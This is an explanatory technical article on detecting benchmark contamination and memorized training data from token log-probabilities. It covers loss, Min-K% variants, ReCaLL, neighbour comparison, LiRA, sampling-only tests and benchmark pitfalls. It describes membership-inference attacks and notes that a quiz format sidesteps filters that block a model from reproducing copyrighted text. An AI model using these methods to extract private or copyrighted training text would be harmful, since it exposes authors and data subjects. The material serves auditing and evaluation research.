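# Using token log-probabilities to detect benchmark contamination and memorized training data

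## Token probabilities, memorization and levels of access

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are also on the web, so their questions can end up in the training data. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may answer questions from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. Developers often don't disclose their training data, which makes contamination hard to prove. Authors who suspect that a developer used their books face much the same problem, as do patients whose records may be in a training set.

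An outside auditor usually cannot search a model's training data, but can sometimes submit a text to the model and see the probability it assigns to each word. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data than to comparable new text, so a surprisingly high probability is a clue that the text was in the training data. Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are called non-members. A membership score is a number computed from the model's output on a text, meant to be higher for members.

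### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

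The same machinery applies to a text that somebody else wrote. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the tokens before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* that finding these factors for an existing text takes a single forward pass (one run of the model over the whole text) and no generation. In this procedure, called teacher forcing, the model receives the real preceding tokens at every position, even if it would have generated different ones.

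Products of this kind shrink quickly as tokens are added. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of 50 tokens at 90% each, which have a joint probability of about 0.5%, and 100 such tokens, which have about 0.0027%. For a few pages of ordinary prose, the product is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives a token, based on the tokens before it. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean the token was more expected. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 becomes −0.22 and a probability of 0.01 becomes −4.61.

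The sum of the log-probabilities still falls as a text gets longer, which makes a paragraph hard to compare with a sentence. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives the average loss, the quantity that training reduces. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the "exponentiated average negative log-likelihood of a sequence". If every token of a text has probability 0.8, the average loss is 0.22 and the perplexity is 1.25. With a probability of 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10, the same perplexity as a choice among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

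None of these numbers is, by itself, evidence that a model was trained on a text. A line that counts from 1 to 50 has a very low loss in any competent model, whether or not the line was in its training data. Membership tests differ mainly in how they try to separate the effect of training on a text from the text's general predictability.

### Membership, memorization and benchmark scores

A report that a model is "contaminated" may mean that the text was in the training data, that the model memorized it, or that exposure to it raised a benchmark score. None of these claims implies the next.

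Whether a text counts as a member of the training data depends on what counts as the same text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could reproduce exactly from the first. They deleted those exact sequences from the training data and trained again, but the new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping passages had survived the deletion, and some sequences were simple patterns that a model could continue without having seen them. When the filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to around 1%. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, therefore count a text as a member if the training data contain any sequence within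 a distance of it chosen in advance. With benchmarks, a model may also have learned from a paraphrase of a question, from the document behind the question, or from a discussion of the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats these as different mechanisms that inflate scores to different degrees. A test based on the probability of a question's exact wording is best suited to detecting verbatim copies.

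A model has memorized a training text when it holds information about that specific text, shown by a probability too high to be explained by the text's predictability. A text can be in the training data without being memorized. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times into an early stretch of a small model's training and then continued training on fresh text. The difference in loss between inserted and held-out questions shrank steadily, and with enough fresh text the difference in accuracy disappeared.

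Reproducing a text also does not prove that a model memorized it. The 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues shows that a capable model given a passage and told to repeat it does so equally well for training text and new prose. Evidence of memorization comes from comparing the model's results on a text with its results on similar texts that it cannot have seen.

A claim that contamination inflated a benchmark score needs evidence beyond signs of memorization. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) planted labelled test items in the training data of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanked-out words. In one setting, the model was 15 percentage points better at recalling the labels of items it had seen than at guessing those of unseen items, but after fine-tuning on the task, its advantage on the seen items was below one point. When the planted items came early in training,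 however, the advantage on the task was larger than the measured memorization, so a weak memorization signal does not rule out an inflated score.

Log-probabilities can reveal contamination that has not affected a model's benchmark score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems. With a single copy, almost every model reached a lower loss on the test set than their fitted curves predict for clean data at any amount of computing power. But scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies and jumped at around a hundred.

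To measure how much exposure changes a score, a researcher has to compare results on the same questions with and without exposure. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of adapters (small sets of additional weights), each on the answers to a different half of a set of new programming tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points. The answers depended on private facts that a model could not work out through skill, so these figures show that the effect exists but cannot be used to correct scores on ordinary benchmarks.

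### What an auditor can read

Writers on audits often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but disagree on the boundaries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts sampling probabilities as grey-box information. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, Wu and Cao (2025) assume a black-box attacker can compute losses, and reserve "gray-box" for an attacker who knows part of the training data. Stating what the auditor receives is safer than relying on these labels.

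| Access | What the auditor reads | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only access | The text the model writes | Whether the model completes a passage; accuracy on original and reworded questions; the frequency of outputs common enough to turn up |
| Generation log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of tokens the model itself has just written | The probability of the model's own answer |
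| Scoring access | The log-probability of each token in any text the auditor submits | Loss, perplexity, Min-K% Prob (a score built on a text's least probable tokens), and the probability of an exact continuation |
| Full next-token distribution | The probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position | The rank of each token, scores that adjust for the spread of the distribution, and continuation probabilities under other sampling settings |
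| Weights | The model's parameters and internal activations | All of the above, tests on the activations, and the effects of further training |

Text-only access is enough to detect some memorization. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares accuracy on published questions with accuracy on paraphrases that test the same skill. A model with the skill should do equally well on both, so higher accuracy on the published questions suggests memorization. However, this method misses memorization that does not change an answer, and the MATH experiment shows how much memorization can go undetected as a result.

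Generation log-probabilities are only a small improvement over text for this purpose, because the auditor needs the probability of a particular benchmark question and the model returns probabilities only for the text it generates. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced this limitation with closed commercial models and used a weaker test, based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of a reply. Some interfaces also list the most probable alternatives at each step. If such an interface lets the auditor cut a text at any point and ask for the next token, the auditor can work through the text one request at a time. However, the probabilities of tokens outside the list remain unknown, and Min-K% Prob depends on those improbable tokens.

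Fewer methods need the full distribution rather than scoring access alone. One is Min-K%++, a later relative of Min-K% Prob, which compares each token's log-probability with the mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary. Niu and colleagues list it as the only method in their experiments that needs more than token scores.

Access to a model's weights allows the widest range of tests, including the search for traces of contamination in internal activations that *Excess Separability* describes. The weights do not include the training data, so an auditor still has to infer whether a text was part of it. More access also does not always make an audit better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied these three resources across three audit tasks, none of which was contamination detection. They found that access was decisive for detecting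 manipulated evidence, but less important than data and computing power for estimating unfairness.

### The cost of sampling instead of scoring

Suppose that an auditor gives a model the start of a memorized passage, and that the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of the next 50 tokens. The extraction probability, meaning the probability that the model writes the exact continuation, is

p = 0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014.

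With text-only access, the auditor has to keep sampling until the continuation appears. Each attempt misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, rearrange this to find how many attempts it takes to see the text at least once with confidence c:

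n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Generating the sequence at least once with 90% confidence takes ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p) samples, or about 161,000. With scoring access, one pass returns fifty log-probabilities of −0.223 each, which sum to −11.16, and the exponential of that sum is exactly p. Small changes in the token probabilities greatly change the number of samples needed. If each token had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, about 450 samples would be enough.

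The calculation assumes that the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. Many interfaces let the user lower the temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). In this example, greedy decoding would produce the passage on the first attempt, because a token with probability 0.8 is always the most likely one. But it fails if even one token of the passage ranks second. Hayes and colleagues show a case in which greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, then picked a different 37th token and never returned to the true text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step would have produced the true continuation 16.2% of the time.

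A failure to find the text is also hard to interpret. If the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.2, the continuation would have a probability of about 10^−35. An auditor who draws 10,000 samples will most likely see no match whether the probability is 0.000014 or 10^−35, but a scoring pass immediately distinguishes the two.

### Error rates and p-values

Using a membership score to classify a text as a member or non-member requires a threshold, and any threshold produces errors. The most common summary of a score's performance, AUC (area under the curve), doesn't require one. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. If 100 members and 100 non-members form 10,000 pairs, and the member scores higher in 7,000 of them, the AUC is 0.70.

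AUC can mislead when a test is used to support an accusation, because it averages the test's true-positive rate over all possible false-positive rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) quotes an earlier objection that more than half of the AUC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, at which no one would use a test. Many researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, which *ReCaLL* (2024) sets at 1%. If the threshold that wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 non-members correctly identifies 50 of 1,000 members, the true-positive rate is 5% at a 1% false-positive rate. This measure and AUC can differ sharply. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*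 (2021) reports that an attack based on loss alone identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when members are rare. Suppose the test in the example above runs on 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members. It will flag about 5 members and 99 non-members, so about 95% of the texts it flags will be false positives.

The p-value for a single result is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the text were a non-member. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compute it from matched controls, which are known non-members chosen to resemble the tested text in everything except membership. With N controls, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of controls that score at least as high as the text. If none of 99 controls reaches the text's score, p = 1/100 = 0.01, the lowest p-value possible with 99 controls. The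 calculation is valid only if the controls are comparable to the text. If they are newer or harder to predict, a low p-value may reflect that difference rather than training.

A p-value is not the probability that the text is a non-member. Nor does a high p-value show that the text was absent from the training data, since training on it may have left no measurable trace. An auditor who tests 1,000 non-members at a threshold of 0.01 should expect to wrongly flag about ten of them, so Niu and colleagues add a procedure that limits the expected share of non-members among the flagged documents.

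## How a single text is scored

An ideal membership score would remove the effect of a text's general predictability and leave only the effect of training on it:

score(x) = log-probability of text x under the model − log-probability x would have had without training on it

An auditor with scoring access can compute the first term but cannot compute the second, because nobody has a copy of the model that is identical except that it was never trained on x. Most membership scores replace the second term with something the auditor can measure.

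### Average loss and the zlib ratio

The simplest score leaves the second term out. *PDR* (2026) writes it as the average log-probability of the text's T tokens:

s(x) = (1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the tokens before it. The score is the negative of the average loss, so a higher score is evidence that the text was in the training data.

Loss alone is a weak test of membership because some texts are much easier to predict than others, and these differences are usually far larger than the effect of training on a text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows this with an image classifier trained on half of a picture collection. None of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss had been used in training, but neither had 52% of the 1% with the lowest loss, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. A low loss was therefore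 no evidence that a picture had been used in training, although a high loss was good evidence that it had not. A high loss is weaker evidence for large language models, because many of their training texts are used only once, and a text full of rare words can keep a high loss even after training.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes what goes wrong when researchers use low loss to search for memorized text. The team generated 200,000 samples with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and sorted them by perplexity. Near the top were many texts that were merely repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over. One remedy was to divide the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a general-purpose file compressor:

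zlib ratio(x) = average loss of x / compressed length of x in bits

A lower ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. The compressor replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance, so a hundred repetitions of "I love you" shrink to a few dozen bytes. Dividing the loss by such a small number gives a high ratio, so the text ranks lower as a likely member of the training data. Ordinary prose with the same loss compresses much less and has a lower ratio.

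However, zlib only detects patterns within the text itself. A stock phrase that occurs once compresses about as badly as an unusual phrase of the same length. The ratio also depends on length, because doubling a text roughly doubles its compressed size but need not change its average loss. This did not matter in the original experiment, where every sample had 256 tokens, but it distorts comparisons between short and long benchmark questions.

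The same paper describes other substitutes for the missing term. One is the loss of a smaller GPT-2 model, which has less capacity to memorize. Another is the perplexity of the same text in lower case, since a model's recall of a memorized passage may depend on the exact capitalization.

### Min-K% Prob

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, so their log-probabilities are close to zero and have little room to rise. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at the hardest tokens. They hypothesized that an unseen text tends to contain a few words with very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data is less likely to.

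To compute Min-K% Prob, an auditor takes the log-probability of every token, keeps the K% with the lowest values and averages them:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), summed over the E least probable tokens

Suppose a text has ten tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.02, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.6. The mean of all ten log-probabilities is about −1.03. With K = 20, the Min-K% score averages only the log-probabilities of the two least probable tokens, 0.02 and 0.05. These are −3.91 and −3.00, so the score is about −3.45.

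Suppose that training on the text lifts these two tokens to 0.2 and 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean rises by about 0.41, to −0.62, and the Min-20% score rises by about 2.05, to −1.41. The second increase is five times as large because the same improvement is averaged over two tokens instead of ten.

An average of two tokens varies more from text to text than an average of ten, so the larger change in the Min-K% score makes it a better test only if the extra signal is larger than the extra variation. The advantage also depends on which tokens training affects. If training had instead raised the tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.8, the mean log-probability would have risen by 0.12 and the Min-20% score would not have changed.

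Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on a held-out validation set, found that 20 worked best, and used it in all their experiments. Wu and Cao see the dependence on a preset K and threshold as a practical drawback.

### Correcting for common words

A text in plain language can get a high Min-K% score even if the model was never trained on it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two short texts. The unseen one uses everyday words such as "boys" and "great" and scores −0.88. The one from the training data contains "erudite" and "conundrum" and scores −2.94, so Min-K% wrongly ranks the unseen text as more likely to be training data.

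Their method, DC-PDD, gives more weight to a high probability when the token is rare in general. The auditor first estimates each token's frequency f from a large public corpus, because the real training data are unavailable. For English, the paper uses about 15 gigabytes of C4, a collection of web text. Each token then contributes

α_t = −p(x_t | x_<t) × log f(x_t)

If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, a token that makes up 1% of the corpus contributes 2.3 to the score, and one that occurs once in a million tokens contributes 6.9. The final score is the average of these contributions, each capped so that a few tokens cannot dominate it. Only the first occurrence of a repeated token counts, since a model usually raises the probability of a word that has already appeared in the text.

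DC-PDD works with ordinary scoring access and needs no second model, but its frequency count ignores context. "Francisco" is a rare word that is almost certain after "San", so it adds a lot to the score whether or not the model has seen the text. The cap limits this problem, but its value can change what the score measures. The paper sets it to 10 for one benchmark of book extracts and to 0.01 for two other benchmarks. At 0.01, a token with a frequency of one in a million reaches the cap when the model gives it a probability of only 0.0007. The score then does little more than count the tokens whose probabilities are not extremely low.

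### Comparing a token with its alternatives

A probability of 0.2 may be high or low for its position. After "My favourite colour is", it could make a token the leading candidate, but after "The capital of France is", it would mean that the model strongly favours something else. Min-K%++ takes the rest of the distribution into account:

z_t = (log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t is the mean log-probability over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability, and σ_t is the standard deviation with the same weights. As in Min-K%, the final score is the average of the lowest K% of the token scores.

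*Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a vocabulary of ten tokens and two positions at which the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other nine tokens at the first position share the remaining 0.8 equally. The mean log-probability is then −2.26, the standard deviation 0.32 and the score +2.0. At the second position, suppose one rival has 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each. The mean is then −0.93, the standard deviation 1.20 and the score −0.57. Min-K% would treat the two tokens identically because both have a probability of 0.2.

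The theoretical case for Min-K%++ comes from continuous data. The paper argues that training tends to place examples at or near local peaks of a model's learned probability, where any small change makes an example less likely. It illustrates this by altering single pixels in an image generator's training images. Tokens can't be changed by such small amounts, so the extension to text rests on analogy and has to be tested on language models.

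Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, criticize the comparison with the mean. A token can have the same Min-K%++ score at a position where the model was unsure and at one where it was confident in a different token. They regard the second case as stronger evidence that the text is new, and replace the mean with the log-probability of the model's top prediction:

g_t = (log p(x_t | x_<t) − log p(top token | x_<t)) / σ_t

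The value is zero when the actual token is the top prediction and negative otherwise. In the example above, the two positions get 0 and −1.07.

At each position, training lowers the scores of wrong tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it makes the largest corrections where the model gave a wrong token a high probability. Kwak and Kim therefore expect a text from the training data to contain fewer such mistakes. They also average the gaps over a sliding window, because memorized material usually comes in phrases, and then take the mean of the lowest K% of windows.

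Both methods need the full distribution at every position to calculate σ_t. Calculating the gap takes only the log-probabilities of the actual token and the top token, so an auditor with less access could use an unnormalized version. Neither method fully distinguishes text the model was trained on from text that is merely predictable. An unseen text made of clichés will match the model's top prediction at most positions. A text seen once in training may still score as unseen, because one exposure may not be enough to correct a confident mistake.

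### Changing the context or the wording

The score in *ReCaLL* measures how a text's log-probability changes when other text comes first. The auditor joins several known non-members into a prefix P, then scores the target text with and without it:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x)

LL is the log-likelihood, the sum of the token log-probabilities. Both values are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less likely. If the prefix lowers one text's log-likelihood from −100 to −120 and another's from −130 to −135, their scores are 1.20 and 1.04, and the first text is more likely to be a member. The paper found that an unfamiliar prefix tends to lower the log-likelihood of members more than that of non-members. One interpretation it offers is that text in the context acts similarly to further training, which disturbs predictions that depend on memorization.

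ReCaLL needs two passes per text and a prefix made of texts that are certainly non-members, such as articles published after the model's release. Results depend heavily on the choice of prefix. On Wikipedia passages of length 128, one fixed prefix for all texts gave an AUC of 0.878. Choosing a separate prefix for each text gave 0.776 with the most similar passages and 0.610 with the least similar. Recent articles in the prefix may also make other recent articles easier to predict, so a low score could reflect a text's date instead of its absence from the training data.

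*Fine-tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea by fine-tuning the model on a small set of non-members and measuring how much each text's perplexity or Min-K% score changes. Fine-tuning considerably lowered the perplexity of other unseen texts from the same domain but barely changed that of members. The method requires permission to fine-tune the model and shares ReCaLL's risk of confusing membership with similarity to the chosen non-members.

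An auditor can also leave the context alone and change the text. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, create slightly altered copies, or neighbours, and compare their losses with that of the original:

difference(x) = loss(x) − average loss of the neighbours of x

A strongly negative value suggests that the text was in the training data, since a model that has not trained on it should assign about the same probability to the original and its neighbours. The researchers make the neighbours by using BERT to propose replacements for single words. Hiding a word completely could lead to a replacement that reverses the meaning, such as "bad" for "great" in "The movie was great". They therefore leave the word in place but partly obscure its internal representation, and keep the 100 best variants.

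The assumption that original and neighbours are equally likely is doubtful. A writer's own word often fits better than a substitute, which gives the original a lower loss even if the model never saw it. Shi and colleagues point out that the procedure is identical to DetectGPT, a method for recognizing machine-written text. A passage that the model wrote could therefore get the score of a member even if it was never in the training data.

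### LiRA: training models with and without the text

Reference models come closest to measuring the missing term directly. In the simplest version, the auditor subtracts a text's loss under one other model. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many models to estimate what the result would look like in both cases:

1. Draw many random training sets from data similar to the target model's, and include the text in half of them.
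2. Train a reference model on each set.
3. Record each reference model's confidence p in the correct answer and rescale it as log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values approximately normally distributed.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the text and another to the values from models trained without it.
5. Compute the same value for the target model and compare how well each distribution accounts for it:

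Λ = density of the value among models trained with the text / density among models trained without it

An example using losses, without the rescaling, shows the benefit. A difficult text might have an average loss of 2.0 in models trained with it and 2.4 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. An easy text might have averages of 0.50 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Although its loss is much lower, a target loss of 0.50 gives a ratio of only 1.08, because models trained without the text have almost the same loss.

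LiRA is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, according to which a test on the exact likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses detects at least as many members as any other test with the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers are normally distributed.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to train the reference models. The original experiments used 64 for the largest image dataset and 256 for each of the other datasets. Each example was in half of the training sets, so the same models could be used to score all of them. An offline version that needs less computation trains only models without the text and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be among them. Even this is impractical for a large commercial model, because the auditor would have to train comparable models on comparable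 data.

A reference model is much less useful when its training data differs from the target model's. Mattern and colleagues tested a single reference model against a small GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on news summaries. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 18.9% of members when the reference data came from the same source, but less than 5% when it came from other news categories or another collection. The target model matters too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. That ratio should be close to one in a language model trained on most of its texts only once.

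| Score | Passes through the tested model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | Nothing |
| zlib ratio | 1 | A file compressor |
| Min-K% Prob | 1 | A value for K |
| DC-PDD | 1 | Token counts from a large public corpus |
| Min-K%++ and Gap-K% | 1 | The full next-token distribution |
| ReCaLL | 2 | Known non-members from the same domain |
| Neighbour comparison | 101 with 100 neighbours | A model that proposes word replacements |
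| LiRA | 1 | Dozens or hundreds of reference models |

### Setting a threshold

A membership score can't be interpreted on its own. The ten-token text in the worked example scored −1.41 after training, while the unseen text of everyday words in the DC-PDD illustration scored −0.88. A threshold of −1.5 would label both as members, and a threshold of −1.0 would label only the unseen text as a member. Scores also vary with the model, the tokenizer and the type of text. Code, for example, usually has a lower loss than poetry because its syntax is fixed.

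An auditor has to set the threshold using texts already known to be in or out of the training data. To test GPT-3 for copyrighted books, Shi and colleagues collected 50 books that earlier work had found ChatGPT had memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. They took 100 extracts of 512 words from each book and chose the threshold that classified the most extracts correctly.

This threshold may not suit other books. Books that a chatbot has memorized are probably famous and widely quoted, so an obscure book in the training data could score lower. The new books may differ from the old ones in subject and style. Maximizing accuracy also treats wrongly flagging a book as no worse than missing one that was in the training data.

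An auditor who has only matched controls can instead choose a threshold that gives a low false-positive rate among those controls. The best controls for a benchmark would be unpublished questions by the same authors, with the same format and difficulty, but few benchmarks have them. LiRA provides a separate comparison for every text, but its users still have to choose a threshold for the ratio that keeps the false-positive rate low.

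### Tests that use only sampled text

An auditor who sees only a model's text output cannot compute any of these scores. Researchers have devised several tests for this situation, which they often compare with the probability-based scores.

Guided completion tests whether a model can finish a benchmark item. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) give the model the names of the dataset and split (such as the test set), the beginning of an item and its label, if it has one, and ask for the exact continuation. They then use a second prompt to request a continuation without naming the dataset. They compare both outputs with the original, using one measure of shared wording and one of similar meaning. If naming the dataset significantly improves the match over a sample of ten items, they label the split contaminated. In a second version, GPT-4 judges the completions, and one exact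 match or two near-exact matches are enough to label the split contaminated.

One example comes from WNLI, a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to. The item describes a dog that chased a cat up a tree and continues, "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 completed the item exactly, with "The cat waited at the top." With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning.

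The match in this example can mislead because many WNLI answers just replace the pronoun with a noun. A model that has learned this format from other items could produce the right sentence without having seen this one, and the dataset's name would cue the format. Long, distinctive continuations are better evidence. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) adds that it is unclear how the choice of opening segment affects the completion, and therefore the result.

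In a multiple-choice quiz, the model only has to recognize an item. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) offers the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". For example, one original says that a hotel chain "has announced it is investing £35m", and an altered version says that it "has revealed it is allocating £35m". The paper treats consistently picking the original as a sign of memorization. Because the model answers with a single letter, the quiz also avoids filters that stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text.

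Models often favour certain answer positions, so the researchers first run a quiz in which all four texts are altered versions. They then place the originals in the positions that the model chose less often than chance. The best accuracy in any of these positions is their upper estimate of contamination. For the lower estimate, they correct for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model picks the original, and p_e is the share on which it picked the same position in the first quiz. If the model picks the original 60% of the time in a position that it chose 10% of the time in the first quiz, κ is about 0.56, and the estimated range is 56% to 60%.

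This procedure corrects for position but not for style. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* notes that altered versions often read less naturally than the original. A model could choose the original for that reason alone, just as the original can have a lower loss than its neighbours. The first quiz cannot reveal this preference because it contains no originals, but running the quiz with originals on comparable non-members would. The paper also proposes asking the model for the original order of the dataset's examples, which avoids altering their words.

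CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, looks for unusual similarity among repeated answers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reason that a model which has memorized an answer will keep returning to it even when sampling is random. The test has four steps:

1. Generate one answer with greedy decoding.
2. Generate further answers by random sampling. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, follows the original setup with 50 samples at a temperature of 0.8.
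3. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each sample into the greedy answer, using at most the first 100 tokens.
4. Calculate the share of samples within 5% of the maximum length, which means five edits for 100 tokens. If this share exceeds 1%, classify the item as contaminated.

With 50 samples, one near-copy makes up 2% of the total, which is enough to trigger the original threshold. CDD compares the samples with the model's own greedy answer instead of the benchmark's official answer. It can therefore detect a leaked paraphrase or alternative solution, but it doesn't directly link the model's output to the benchmark's text.

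Dong and colleagues justify the test with a calculation. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of reproducing a particular 100-token answer is about 0.6%, so repeated near-copies would be surprising. But at 0.99 per token, the chance is about 37%. A capable model may well be that confident when solving an easy problem in a standard format, even if it hasn't seen the problem before.

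CDD can also miss contamination that log-probabilities reveal. Training can make an answer many orders of magnitude more probable and still leave it too improbable to appear in 50 samples. Sela observed this kind of failure in small models trained on planted benchmark items, where CDD often did no better than chance while perplexity and Min-K% detected the contamination.

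## Single-text scores tried on models with known training data

To test a membership score, researchers need texts known to be in a model's training data and comparable texts known to be absent from it. Most developers keep their training data secret, so in the first tests researchers inferred membership from dates. This made the scores look much better than they are.

### WikiMIA and the blind baselines

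Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob in 2023 on WikiMIA, their benchmark of Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 served as members, because large models routinely train on Wikipedia. Pages from 2023 onwards served as non-members, because they were newer than the models' training data. Other groups soon applied the same design to Stack Exchange posts and Chinese patents. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report that several papers obtained an AUC of about 0.8 with such data, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

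However, old and new pages differ in more than membership. A page about an event in 2023 contains names and topics that hardly anyone wrote about in 2016, so a program can learn to date a page from its words. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested the extent of this distribution shift with a blind baseline, a bag-of-words classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in a text, without any access to the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark.

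The baseline's success means that a high AUC on WikiMIA is no evidence that Min-K% Prob and its relatives work, though it does not prove them useless. A model may assign low probabilities to the text of a page from 2023 because its training data did not cover the people and events described there. An older page would probably get a better score even from a model that had never trained on Wikipedia, if the model had trained on newspaper reports of the events in that older page.

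### Held-out text from the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues avoided the problem of dates in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) by using the Pile, a public collection of text on which the research group EleutherAI had trained its open Pythia models. They took members from the Pile's training data and non-members from the part its makers had held out for validation. The resulting benchmark, MIMIR, covers seven of the Pile's domains. The attacks often barely beat random guessing on it.

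A held-out text in MIMIR may not be new to the model, because many passages occur in both the training and held-out parts of the Pile. Duan's team therefore removed any held-out text that shared more than 80% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) with the training data. This threshold is lenient, and Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OLMO-DETECT* that the remaining non-members still shared over 30% of their 13-grams with the training data in every domain measured. A non-member that the model has partly seen resembles a member, which pushes the AUC towards 0.5.

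The filter can also raise the AUC. It removes widely copied text from the non-members but not from the members, so the two groups no longer come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues cite a later analysis in which a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of the splits. They think the only sound procedure is to remove duplicates from the whole collection and then split it at random, which is impossible once a model has been trained.

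### LiRA with more than 4,000 models

The simple scores may have performed near chance on the Pile because they are too crude without reference models, or because a large model retains too little about most of its training texts for any test to detect. To investigate, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA, an attack that compares a text's result in models trained with and without it, on far larger datasets than anyone had used before.

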